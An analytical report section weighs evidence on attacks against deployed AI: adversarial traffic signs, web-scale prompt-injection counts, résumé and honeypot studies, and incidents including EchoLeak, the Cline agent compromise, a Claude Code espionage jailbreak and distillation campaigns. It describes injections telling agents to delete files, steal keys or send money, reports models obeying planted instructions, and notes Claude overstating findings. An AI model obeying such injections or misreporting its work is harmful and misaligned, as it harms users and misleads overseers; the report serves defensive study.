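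Tests on production cars have been rare. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed attacks that use stickers or posters to hide a sign or create a false one, and found only two earlier papers that had tested a commercial vehicle. One team didn't identify its car, and the other made a single Tesla model detect a fake sign. In a separate experiment, Nassi and colleagues got real self-driving cars to stop for a flat image of a person. Apruzzese and colleagues note that the developers wanted the cars to stop for anything with a human outline, so the experimenters had succeeded by guessing that policy.

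Wang and colleagues tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They agreed with the manufacturers not to name the four, but chose them from a list of five: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They tried three published attacks that hide a stop sign or a speed-limit sign from the software, all of which had transferred from one research model to another. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and computed each one on two substitute models. Most of the cars recognised only one of the two types of sign, which left 30 combinations of attack, substitute model, sign type and car. They drove towards each sign three times at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park.

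The cars recognised every unaltered sign. The attacks failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked all three times in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. That is a success rate of 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar models in the original papers. The published rates didn't predict which attack would work on a given car. The attack with the best published rate, 89.8%, didn't work on any of the cars, while one with a published rate of 18.9% worked all three times in one combination.

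One reason for the gap may be that the cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four models still acted on the sign. Because one correct reading is enough for such a car, an attacker hiding a sign must fool the camera at every moment when it might read the sign, while an attacker creating a false sign needs to succeed only once.

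For example, if a car gets ten independent chances to read a sign, and a sticker hides the sign from the camera 90% of the time, the sign has about a 35% chance of staying hidden throughout (0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). A false sign that fools the camera 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of registering at least once. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with this kind of memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full knowledge of the model. The same effect makes the Tesla result less surprising, since creating a false sign is easier than hiding a real one.

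Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't keep the sign in memory resisted all six attacks it faced, and the only car that the attacks fooled did keep signs in memory. The attacks probably also failed because the cars' models differ from the substitute models the researchers had practised on. Raff and colleagues cite supporting research by Richards and colleagues, which found that in realistic settings, attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with complete knowledge.

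Three runs per combination are few, and the test may understate or overstate the danger. A slow approach in bright sunlight gives a camera more chances to read a sign than it would have in traffic, so faster driving might have helped the attacker. But Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to display the sign. They didn't test whether a driver would also have missed it or whether a car would have failed to brake. They still considered two perfect results on a popular car serious enough to report to its manufacturer.

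### When a more robust model pays for itself

Training a model to resist adversarial examples usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues propose a simple rule for deciding when such training is worthwhile. Let A be the accuracy of the normal model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model. The rule favours the robust model by assuming that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs.

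If an attack costs the company no more than an ordinary error and training costs nothing, the robust model is worth using only when z is less than A × p. Take a normal model with 95% accuracy and 10,000 inputs, of which 1%, or 100, are attacks. The model makes 495 errors on the 9,900 ordinary inputs and misclassifies all 100 attacks, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model does better only if it makes fewer than 595 errors on the same inputs, so its accuracy must be above 94.05%, which is 0.95 percentage points below the normal model's 95%.

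Raff and colleagues acknowledge that attacks and ordinary errors often don't cost the same. A bank that lends to the wrong person by mistake may recover the money in court, but a fraudster will have moved it abroad. If an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error, the same reasoning gives a break-even loss of z = kpA / (1 − p + kp). The table shows the accuracy that a robust model must exceed when the normal model is 95% accurate.

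| Cost of an attack compared with an ordinary error | 0.1% of inputs are attacks | 1% of inputs are attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 94.9% | 94.05% |
| 10 times as much | 94.1% | 86.3% |
| 100 times as much | 86.4% | 47.3% |

If attacks made up 1% of inputs, at ten times the cost, the company could accept almost nine percentage points of lost accuracy, and a robust model might well be attractive. The last figure in the table is too extreme to use as advice, because a yes-or-no classifier that is right 47.3% of the time is worse than a coin toss. A company facing such losses should look for a different kind of check.

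The robust model is harder to justify because Raff and colleagues estimate that it can take from 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation to train, and a company that retrains every few months has to repeat that computation each time. The added cost per prediction is higher for a small business than for one that makes billions of predictions.

The hardest number to find is p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Altered advertisements made up about 0.1% of the images Yuan and colleagues studied, but the researchers had searched popular discussions, where advertisers were likely to post. Raff and colleagues recommend that companies check a random sample of predictions by hand, which would at least put a rough upper limit on p.

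The criminal cases also suggest that p should include only attacks that the robust model would stop, because a model trained to resist small computed changes may do nothing against a stolen face or a missing logo. If 1% of inputs are hostile but the model would stop only a tenth of those, the required accuracy at equal costs rises from 94.05% to about 94.9%. Judging by the evidence from phishing and illicit advertising, that share may be even smaller.

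Raff and colleagues generally advise against robust models, but they make exceptions for governments, banks, and businesses whose models become part of other companies' products. They also expect the calculation to change, because a computed attack will eventually become the easiest one left if companies improve only their conventional security.

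## How often do attackers try to manipulate deployed language models?

People make many attempts to manipulate language models, but the attempts are proportionally rare. Researchers have found thousands of public web pages with instructions planted for AI systems, or about 8 in every million pages. Most of the instructions would disrupt or repel an AI system, and very few would steal anything. Unlike the incident catalogues, these studies include attempts that nobody reported. But they have other gaps, and only one of the web searches tested whether the planted instructions work.

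### Two searches of the same archive

In April 2026 Google described a search for indirect prompt injections in several monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Each snapshot contains 2 to 3 billion pages. Software first picked out pages containing phrases typical of known injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. Google then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it looked out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results. Most of the pages picked out in the first step were research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so counting those pages would have been a nearly useless way to measure attacks.

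Google sorted the remaining cases by purpose. Some were pranks, such as invisible text meant to change an AI assistant's tone. Some site owners gave what Google calls helpful guidance, asking assistants to add relevant context to their summaries. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business over its rivals, and one of these prompts appeared to come from automated marketing software. Still others tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading.

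Google labelled only two categories malicious, data theft and destruction. It found a small number of data-theft cases, and the destructive prompts included commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Most prompts in both categories looked like experiments or pranks by individual website owners, and Google saw little use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

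The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no absolute counts, so the rise could be from 50 cases to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The smaller rise could easily be chance, and one person might have caused even the larger one by putting the same hidden text on every page of a website.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion URLs (web addresses) on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), for 3,963 phrases. They checked the 27,860 matches largely by hand, in groups of similar cases, accepting 12,075 as real injections and rejecting the other 57%. The real injections were on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts, or about 10 injections and 8 affected pages per million URLs.

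The paper's overall totals are higher, at 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The extra cases come from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. Khodayari and colleagues searched them only for servers that matched their phrases, so the extra cases help describe injections but can't be used to calculate a rate.

We can't tell how many people are doing this by counting pages or hosts. Almost all of the 542 instructions demanding that AI systems cite a page as a source came from a single website. But 1,018 hosts, half of the total, carried the same message with only small variations, which may mean that they share software or a hosting company. Overall, 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the injections themselves. Another 18% were in material that others supplied for the site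 to host, such as job postings, and the remaining 220, on 127 pages, were in comments and similar contributions from users.

The collection also helps put Google's growth figure in context. When Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive, 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. This doesn't show that the total was stable, because the method misses injections that had disappeared before October 2025. By January 2026, about a third of the injections placed in the visible or hidden elements of a page had also disappeared.

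Both searches probably undercount attacks because they looked for known phrases in text. They would miss instructions in images and many in disguised wording, and Khodayari and colleagues also list languages other than English as a gap in their search. A careful attacker could show the planted text only to visiting AI agents and show Common Crawl a harmless page. Common Crawl also skips pages behind a login, which excludes most social media, and it doesn't include private email, which the EchoLeak demonstration used to attack Microsoft's Copilot. Google has said it will cover social media in a separate study.

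### What the authors of planted instructions want

Khodayari and colleagues inferred the purpose of each injection from its wording. Some injections have more than one purpose, so the shares in the table, calculated from the researchers' counts, add up to more than 100%.

| Aim | Injections | Share of all 15,387 | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 58% | 1,864 |
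| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 27% | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 20% | 245 |
| Replace the system's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 17% | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 | 10% | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 0.1% | 10 |

The most common template is an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers, presumably meant to spoil the data that a crawler collects. Others are traps, such as an instruction for any AI system that fills in a form to include a particular word, so that the site can spot automated applicants.

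It is debatable whether the defensive messages should be counted as attacks. All but 12 of the 4,093 try to override the system's task. That works against the interests of whoever runs the crawler, so they count as attacks in the sense used here. Many people would still side with the site owner, especially when the crawler is copying pages that the owner has asked it to leave alone.

Criminal intent is much rarer. Apart from the 13 attempts at theft, 157 injections on 24 hosts contained commands to delete data or cause similar damage. Google's malicious category covers roughly the same two kinds of attack. If Google found them at a similar rate, its 32% rise is based on a few hundred cases at most, on perhaps a few dozen websites.

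### Whether models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the instructions they had found. They took a random sample of 100 distinct instructions and asked 13 models only to summarise the pages containing them. Each model saw each page in four formats, from plain text to the web server's complete response, for a total of 5,200 trials. The researchers read every answer. We added up their results and found that models followed the planted instruction in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

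| Type of model | Models | Trials | Obeyed | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 3 | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) |
| Medium, open | 5 | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) |
| Large, open | 3 | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) |
| Closed | 2 | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) |

The highest rate, 8%, came from small models reading plain text. Converting a page to plain text removes the markup around a passage, including any sign that human visitors couldn't see it, so the model receives the planted instruction as if it were part of the article. With the other three formats, the average rate across all models was between 0.2% and 1.1%. These rates make the models look more robust than they were, because complete pages were often too long for them, and a model that fails before it can answer hasn't resisted the attack. With the longest format, 26% of trials ended in an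 error.

In six trials, a model warned about an injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

The trials measure how well the existing instructions work. Most of these are crude, so the results don't show what a skilled attacker could do. The trials also tested models rather than deployed systems. A commercial agent may have extra safeguards, but it may also be able to spend money or send email. A model that follows an instruction to write in German won't necessarily follow one to make a payment.

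If an AI system read web pages at random, about 8 in every million would contain injections. If it obeyed 1.6% of those injections, the average rate, it would obey one roughly every 8 million pages. At the worst rate, 8%, it would obey one roughly every 1.5 million. These figures are very rough because nobody browses at random. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the most popular websites and more on some kinds of site, including job listings and shops. An attacker can also send an agent directly to a prepared page, and then the average over the whole web is irrelevant.

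### Reports from security companies

Security companies describe individual pages, and they tend to sound more alarmed. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, says that attackers are now using indirect prompt injection as a weapon. Its main example is a page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and made-up customer comments. Hidden text on the page was meant to persuade any AI system reviewing the ad that the ad had already passed a compliance check. Unit 42 believes this is the first reported case of its kind, but says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad checker.

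Other pages in the same report were written to make AI agents donate money, buy running shoes or send $5,000 to the attacker's account. One contained commands to wipe and crash a computer. The text on a page is good evidence of an attempt, but only evidence such as a payment record or a wiped disk would show that an agent obeyed. Unit 42 grades its cases by what the attacker wanted, because defenders have limited means of seeing which attacks succeed. This can produce odd grades, such as "critical", the highest, for a copyright notice in plain view at the foot of a personal website. Unit 42 classifies the notice as an attempt to obtain sensitive information.

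Forcepoint, another security company, published its findings in the same week as Google. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (2026), by its researcher Sewani, describes ten injections on live websites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the attackers' aims included fraud, destroying data and stealing API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. Sewani writes that an agent reading such a page carries out the instructions as legitimate commands, but in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues the models did this less than 2% of the time. He was more measured when he told the magazine that the impact depends on what the AI system is allowed to do, and that one that can only summarise carries little risk.

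Press coverage of the two reports added to the impression that these attacks are widespread. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for AI agents, although only eight pages in a million contained them.

Unit 42's own article shows why attempted attacks are difficult to count. It opens by telling AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands it quotes. A search for text addressed to AI systems might well pick up this instruction, and somebody would have to read the page to see that it was meant to prevent an attack.

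### Job applications and social networks

Hidden text is far more common where the writer expects to gain from it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in two groups, one covering 17 months and the other six and a half years. The researchers built two detectors for text that software can extract from a file but a person can't see on the page. About 1% of the résumés, or nearly 2,000, contained hidden material that the detectors classified as deliberate.

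More than 90% of the hidden passages contained only data, such as lists of skills or invented experience, and no instructions. Zhang and colleagues call this a form of prompt injection, but it doesn't meet the narrower definition used here because the text doesn't tell the model to do anything. It is closer to filling a web page with invisible keywords, and it may work just as well on software that simply matches words. Fewer than about 200 applicants, or one in a thousand, therefore hid instructions. Even half that rate would be some 60 times the rate of injected pages on the web.

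Duke University's public summary of the paper, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, says that at least 1% of résumés contained "hidden instructions" and that the trend is accelerating as tutorials and templates spread. But the paper itself describes spikes in 2024 followed by a slight fall in the share during the most recent year. The number of such résumés kept growing, but only because the total number of résumés did.

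The counts also don't show whether the trick helped anyone get an interview. Applicants can't see or test the screening software, so they probably don't know whether the trick works. Hiding a line of text takes almost no effort, so an applicant may try it even if they expect it to fail.

Established companies also try to manipulate AI assistants. In February 2026, according to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft found 31 companies that had hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages to make AI assistants remember them favourably. This fits Google's marketing category much better than its theft category, and the companies would be easy to identify.

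Social media remain the largest gap in the evidence, although some data come from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026 and is populated mainly by AI agents. *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* examines 137,014 items from that site. A later page on the same subject, *The Substring Trap*, covers 207,391 posts by AI agents and explains how a mistake in the keyword scanner inflated the result. The scanner first found injections in 9.87% of posts. Correcting three lines of its matching logic reduced the figure to 1.48%.

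Even the lower figure may be unreliable, because the page is self-published and keyword matching can't distinguish an attack from a conversation about attacks. Khodayari and colleagues found that more than half of their matches in Common Crawl were false alarms of this sort, and AI agents that discuss prompt injection with each other would produce many more.

### Decoy servers

*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) describes a honeypot called Ollure, a decoy connected to the internet to record what attackers do. It imitates Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. Ollama doesn't ask for a password by default, and many owners leave it open to anyone on the internet, often by mistake. The researchers ran four copies of the decoy for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026, and recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

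Few of these interactions were attempts to manipulate a model. In 79.4% of them, the sender asked what software the server was running or which models it offered. In another 1.4%, the sender tried to manage the models on the server, usually by downloading new ones. In the remaining 19.3%, the sender used a model, mostly by sending it a prompt. More than half of the prompts were simple sums, and many others were greetings or requests to repeat a word. Elzer and colleagues think the senders were checking whether the server worked and what kind of model it had.

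About 4,100 prompts asked for information about the model or the machine. Some were attempts at manipulation that used role-play or a foreign language to get at hidden instructions or passwords, while others only asked the model its name. Adding the 138 prompts that asked for earlier messages and the 19 that asked for dangerous or otherwise forbidden content brings the total to about 1.5% of all interactions. This is a generous estimate of the share aimed at manipulating the model, although it leaves out a few rarer kinds, such as attempts to make the model use tools on the sender's behalf.

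The attacks on the server were more familiar. People tried to read private files, steal cloud credentials and install software that mines cryptocurrency. These attacks target the computer rather than the model, and would make sense against almost any badly protected server.

The total of 290,887 makes attacks look more widespread than they were. A single address sent 63,690 requests to one copy of the decoy, more than a fifth of the total, while a typical address sent two or three. The total also depended on the decoy's design. The two simple copies, which always gave the same answers, recorded more than twice as many interactions as the two that adapted their replies, although both designs attracted about the same number of addresses. Some visitors were harmless, since companies and researchers routinely scan the whole internet. Shodan and Censys, which supplied part of the web data described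 above, both run such scans.

Two other honeypots produced similar results. Elzer and colleagues report that HIVE-AI, a decoy by Yáñez and Tobón that imitates five AI services, received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe a decoy that imitates 14 services. They emphasise a program for stealing cloud credentials, which arrived from three sources. The program exploited a weakness in the software that connects models to tools, so the attacker did not need to deceive a model.

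Skilled attackers may target language models more than this evidence suggests, because they may recognise decoys. InferD uses prepared answers instead of a model. Hammouchi and Lenzini accept that anyone who asks it a question with a checkable answer can expose it, but they expect only a small minority to do so. The results from Ollure cast some doubt on that. More than a third of the addresses that visited it sent at least one prompt, and sums were the most common kind. Elzer and colleagues had noticed this early on and added arithmetic to the more advanced version of their decoy.

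Ollure recorded no indirect prompt injections, as expected of a server that reads no web pages or email and has no users to target. It also recorded very few jailbreaks. Visitors made only 19 requests for forbidden content, but they asked 501 times to download models whose refusals someone had already removed. Because such models are freely available, attackers have little reason to jailbreak an ordinary model on a stranger's computer. They have more reason to jailbreak the leading commercial models, which outsiders cannot download. Those attempts leave traces mainly in the logs of the companies that run the models, so neither a web search nor a decoy server can count them.

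## Which attacks on deployed language models and agents have succeeded?

Real attackers have got deployed language models to make forbidden images, help with break-ins and, according to the models' developers, supply training material for competitors. An attacker probably also used a prompt injection to steal a publishing key from Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant. Most of these attacks also depended on something more ordinary, such as a leaked password, a false account or an AI agent with more access than it needed. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, could have let an attacker steal confidential data without a stolen password, but there is no evidence that anyone used it against a customer.

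The table lists the main cases in date order, with EchoLeak for comparison.

| Date | System | Attacker | What followed | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot | Twitter users | Abusive posts; Microsoft withdrew the bot | Realized, successful |
| 2024 | Azure OpenAI service | Storm-2139, a ring reselling access | Sexual images of celebrities; misuse of customers' accounts | Realized, successful |
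| June 2025 (publication) | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | Researchers | No known victim | Demonstrated |
| July 2025 | Amazon Q coding extension | Unidentified intruder | A tampered release that failed to run | Realized, attempted |
| September 2025 | Claude Code | A group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state | Break-ins at a few organisations | Realized, successful on Anthropic's account |
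| 2025 | Postmark add-on for AI agents | Unidentified impostor | Secret copies of users' email | Realized, successful, but nobody deceived a model |
| February 2026 | Cline coding tool | Unidentified intruder | Unwanted software in about 4,000 downloads | Realized, successful; prompt injection probable |
| 2026 | Claude and OpenAI's models | Chinese AI companies, according to the developers | Millions of answers collected; benefit unknown | Realized, with attribution disputed |

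### Tay and the Azure resellers

The attack on Tay relied least on anything outside the model, because the attackers only sent it messages. Microsoft confirmed that a group had deliberately exploited a weakness in the bot. Tay posted in public, so anyone could see that the attack had worked, which is rarely true of the later cases.

Storm-2139, the ring whose customers made sexual images of celebrities with Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, combined theft with jailbreaking. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), its members gathered leaked credentials from public sources online, used them to enter other people's accounts on AI services, altered what the services would produce, and resold the access. Some members wrote the tools, and others adapted and sold them, often at several levels of service. Microsoft discovered the activity in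 July 2024, according to the security news site teiss, which also reports evidence that the ring targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

Most of the public evidence comes from Microsoft's lawsuit. Microsoft filed the case under seal in December 2024, and the court unsealed it the following month, according to *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the ring relied on, but this early order doesn't establish that each defendant did what Microsoft alleges. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The Record reported that Microsoft was preparing to refer the case to criminal investigators.

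The closest thing to a response from the accused is a series of emails in which several suspected members blamed one another. The emails support Microsoft's claim that a trade existed, but they are poor evidence of its size. One sender claimed that a single proxy, a service that passes requests to a model, had more than 3,500 users. That sender was accusing someone else of stealing from Microsoft and had a reason to exaggerate.

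The stolen credentials let the ring run up bills on other people's accounts, but users also needed the jailbreaking tools to get past Microsoft's filters and produce the images. Without the credentials, they would have needed accounts of their own, which Microsoft could have traced and closed. Better protection of customers' keys would therefore have disrupted the business even if the model's safeguards had not changed.

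### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Copilot that an attacker could exploit without leaked credentials. Copilot answers an employee's questions by drawing on the files and messages the employee can see, including email from outsiders. An attacker could send the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer a question, it could pass confidential material to the attacker.

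Researchers at the security company Aim found the flaw and told Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers before the researchers published their findings in June 2025. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. That score measures what an attacker could have done, not whether anyone did it.

Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. This is fairly good evidence, because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and the company knew what to look for once it had the researchers' report. It isn't proof, because outsiders can't inspect the records and Microsoft has an interest in finding that no customers were affected.

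Researchers have also found flaws in Amazon's coding tools. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, acknowledges prompt-injection flaws that the security blog Embrace the Red had described. A user had to have a chat open and direct the tool to a malicious file. The tool could then run some commands without asking for approval. The intruder who attacked Amazon Q in the summer of 2025 used a different route.

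### The tampered Amazon Q release

Amazon Q's extension for a popular code editor is open source, so anyone can read its code and propose changes. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), an access token, a kind of digital key, had broader permissions than it should have. An intruder used it to add malicious code, which Amazon's release process automatically included in version 1.84.0.

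JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code ran Amazon's AI tool with an instruction to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the insertion to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July, so the tampered version was available for about six days before Amazon knew about it.

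The syntax error prevented the code from running. McLaughlin's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* reports that AWS said no customer lost data. According to BeyondMachines, a security news site, AWS's first public statement described the attack as an attempt to exploit "a known issue" in its repositories. That description doesn't help Amazon's case, because a company that knows about a weakness has had a chance to fix it.

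BeyondMachines also reports that the attacker contacted journalists and claimed to be exposing Amazon's "AI security theater". If that was the motive, the attack was closer to a protest than a crime for profit. It still counts as a realized attack, because Amazon had not authorised it and the tampered release went to real users.

Everything the intruder achieved in this case depended on the excessive permissions and the automatic release. The model never received the instruction, so we can't tell from this attack whether it would have followed it. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google's researchers thought similar deletion commands on web pages were unlikely to work. But the Amazon intruder had put the command inside the product itself, where there is less reason for a model to reject it.

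### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about thirty organisations. The group first had to get round Claude's safeguards, so the campaign began with an attack on an AI system. The group then broke into a small number of the organisations.

The account comes from Anthropic, which could see the group's conversations with Claude but did not name the victims. So outsiders can't easily check how much the intruders stole or how certain the link to the Chinese state is. China's government routinely denies sponsoring hacking.

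The group had to manipulate Claude to get its help, but the break-ins relied mainly on widely available hacking tools and conventional weaknesses in the victims' computers. According to Anthropic, Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. Skilled hackers could have carried out the same kind of intrusion without an AI system, so the jailbreak's benefit to the group was probably speed and scale.

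### Cline and the stolen publishing key

The Cline case is the best candidate for a prompt injection that led to a real compromise of a software product. In December 2025 Cline set up an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the problem reports on its page at GitHub, a code-sharing site. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account, says that anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report and that the agent could run commands while analysing it. An attacker could plant instructions in a report to make the agent run the attacker's commands, and from there reach the keys that Cline used to publish its software.

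The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline did not act until Khan published his findings on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began to replace the exposed keys, but it deleted the wrong key for the public software library npm and left the exposed one working. On 17 February somebody used that exposed key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

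The altered version installed OpenClaw, the AI personal assistant, without users' permission. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and Rizwan reports that the release contained no other change and the intruder took no user data. Cline withdrew the release after about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. The attack did little harm, but the intruder could have used the same key to distribute much more harmful software.

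*A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. The number of compromised machines is probably lower than the title states, because one machine can download a package several times and automated systems download packages too.

The headline also presents the prompt injection as established. Rizwan's account shows that the flaw could have exposed the key and that an outsider later used it, but it doesn't identify a report that tricked the agent. It does credit Khan with finding signs of compromise in Cline's release process. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds that an account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation opened and closed a series of test reports, the last on 31 January. These facts make prompt injection the most likely explanation. Such an attack would go further than the earlier real cases, which Unit 42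 describes as largely low-impact or anecdotal.

The January tests also make it harder to claim that Khan's article caused the attack. If whoever ran them later stole the key, the attacker had started more than a week before Khan published the article.

Even if the agent did obey a planted instruction, Cline had several other chances to prevent the release. It could have stopped the agent from running commands, kept the agent's work separate from the release process, answered Khan's report in January or deleted the right key in February. Rizwan writes that letting a language model run commands while it reads strangers' text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them. That comparison is useful because it treats the model's obedience as something the designers should have expected. Cline has since removed the agent and stopped using long-lived keys for npm.

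### The extraction campaigns

The largest attacks by volume are the alleged attempts by Chinese companies to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but the American companies object to competitors secretly distilling theirs.

Three of them made such claims in February 2026. Just Security, an American journal of law and policy, reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions. Google described similar attempts against its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, to three companies. MiniMax accounted for about 80% of them and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

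The numbers then rose sharply. In June, Ofonagoro reported a new accusation in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026). In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows Anthropic's figures for the other five. The September figures come from news summaries in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) and Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

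| Company | Exchanges claimed in February | Exchanges claimed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again |

The columns cover different periods, and the 28 million responses in the June accusation may be part of Alibaba's 151 million. Infobae reports that the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts at its peak, an average of up to about 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds.

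The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* says that Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as the work of its own model, Kimi. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of much the same thing. This differs from straightforward copying because passing off another company's answers could earn money or please customers even if nobody used them for training. The customers may also have been victims. Exame reports that some exchanges contained sensitive information from individuals and multinational companies, and that Anthropic didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers where their questions were going.

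On 30 September, OpenAI made a separate accusation against Moonshot, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a central group of them to people linked to Moonshot. A later report, based on anonymous sources, said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had trained their newest models on answers from OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has published records that confirm this.

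### What the accused companies and China say

The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its report. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. In June, Alibaba did not respond to a request for comment from the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper.

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who accused Anthropic of trying to hold back Chinese technology and said the whole industry uses distillation. Three months later, Anthropic added SenseTime to its list of accused companies.

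The dispute became one between governments on 8 September, when the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies in a joint warning. Anthropic accused five of them in one or both of its reports, and the sixth was StepFun. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that distillation was a neutral technique in common use, that the allegations were groundless, and that China would retaliate against any measures based on them. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the warning provided no evidence, and cite the ministry's earlier claim that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

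The charge of a double standard has some merit. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) points out that one could accuse American developers of training on pirated books and articles copied from the web. It also cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used a Moonshot model to generate some of its early training data.

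But those comparisons are relevant to whether distillation is wrong in general, not to the allegation about false accounts. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so an outsider can run them without deceiving the developer, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. A company that opens thousands of accounts under false pretences to get that access is deliberately acting against the operator's interests, so this counts as an attack in the sense used here. Fortune (2026) asked where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. If Anthropic is right about the false accounts, they are clearly fraud.

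### How much the logs prove

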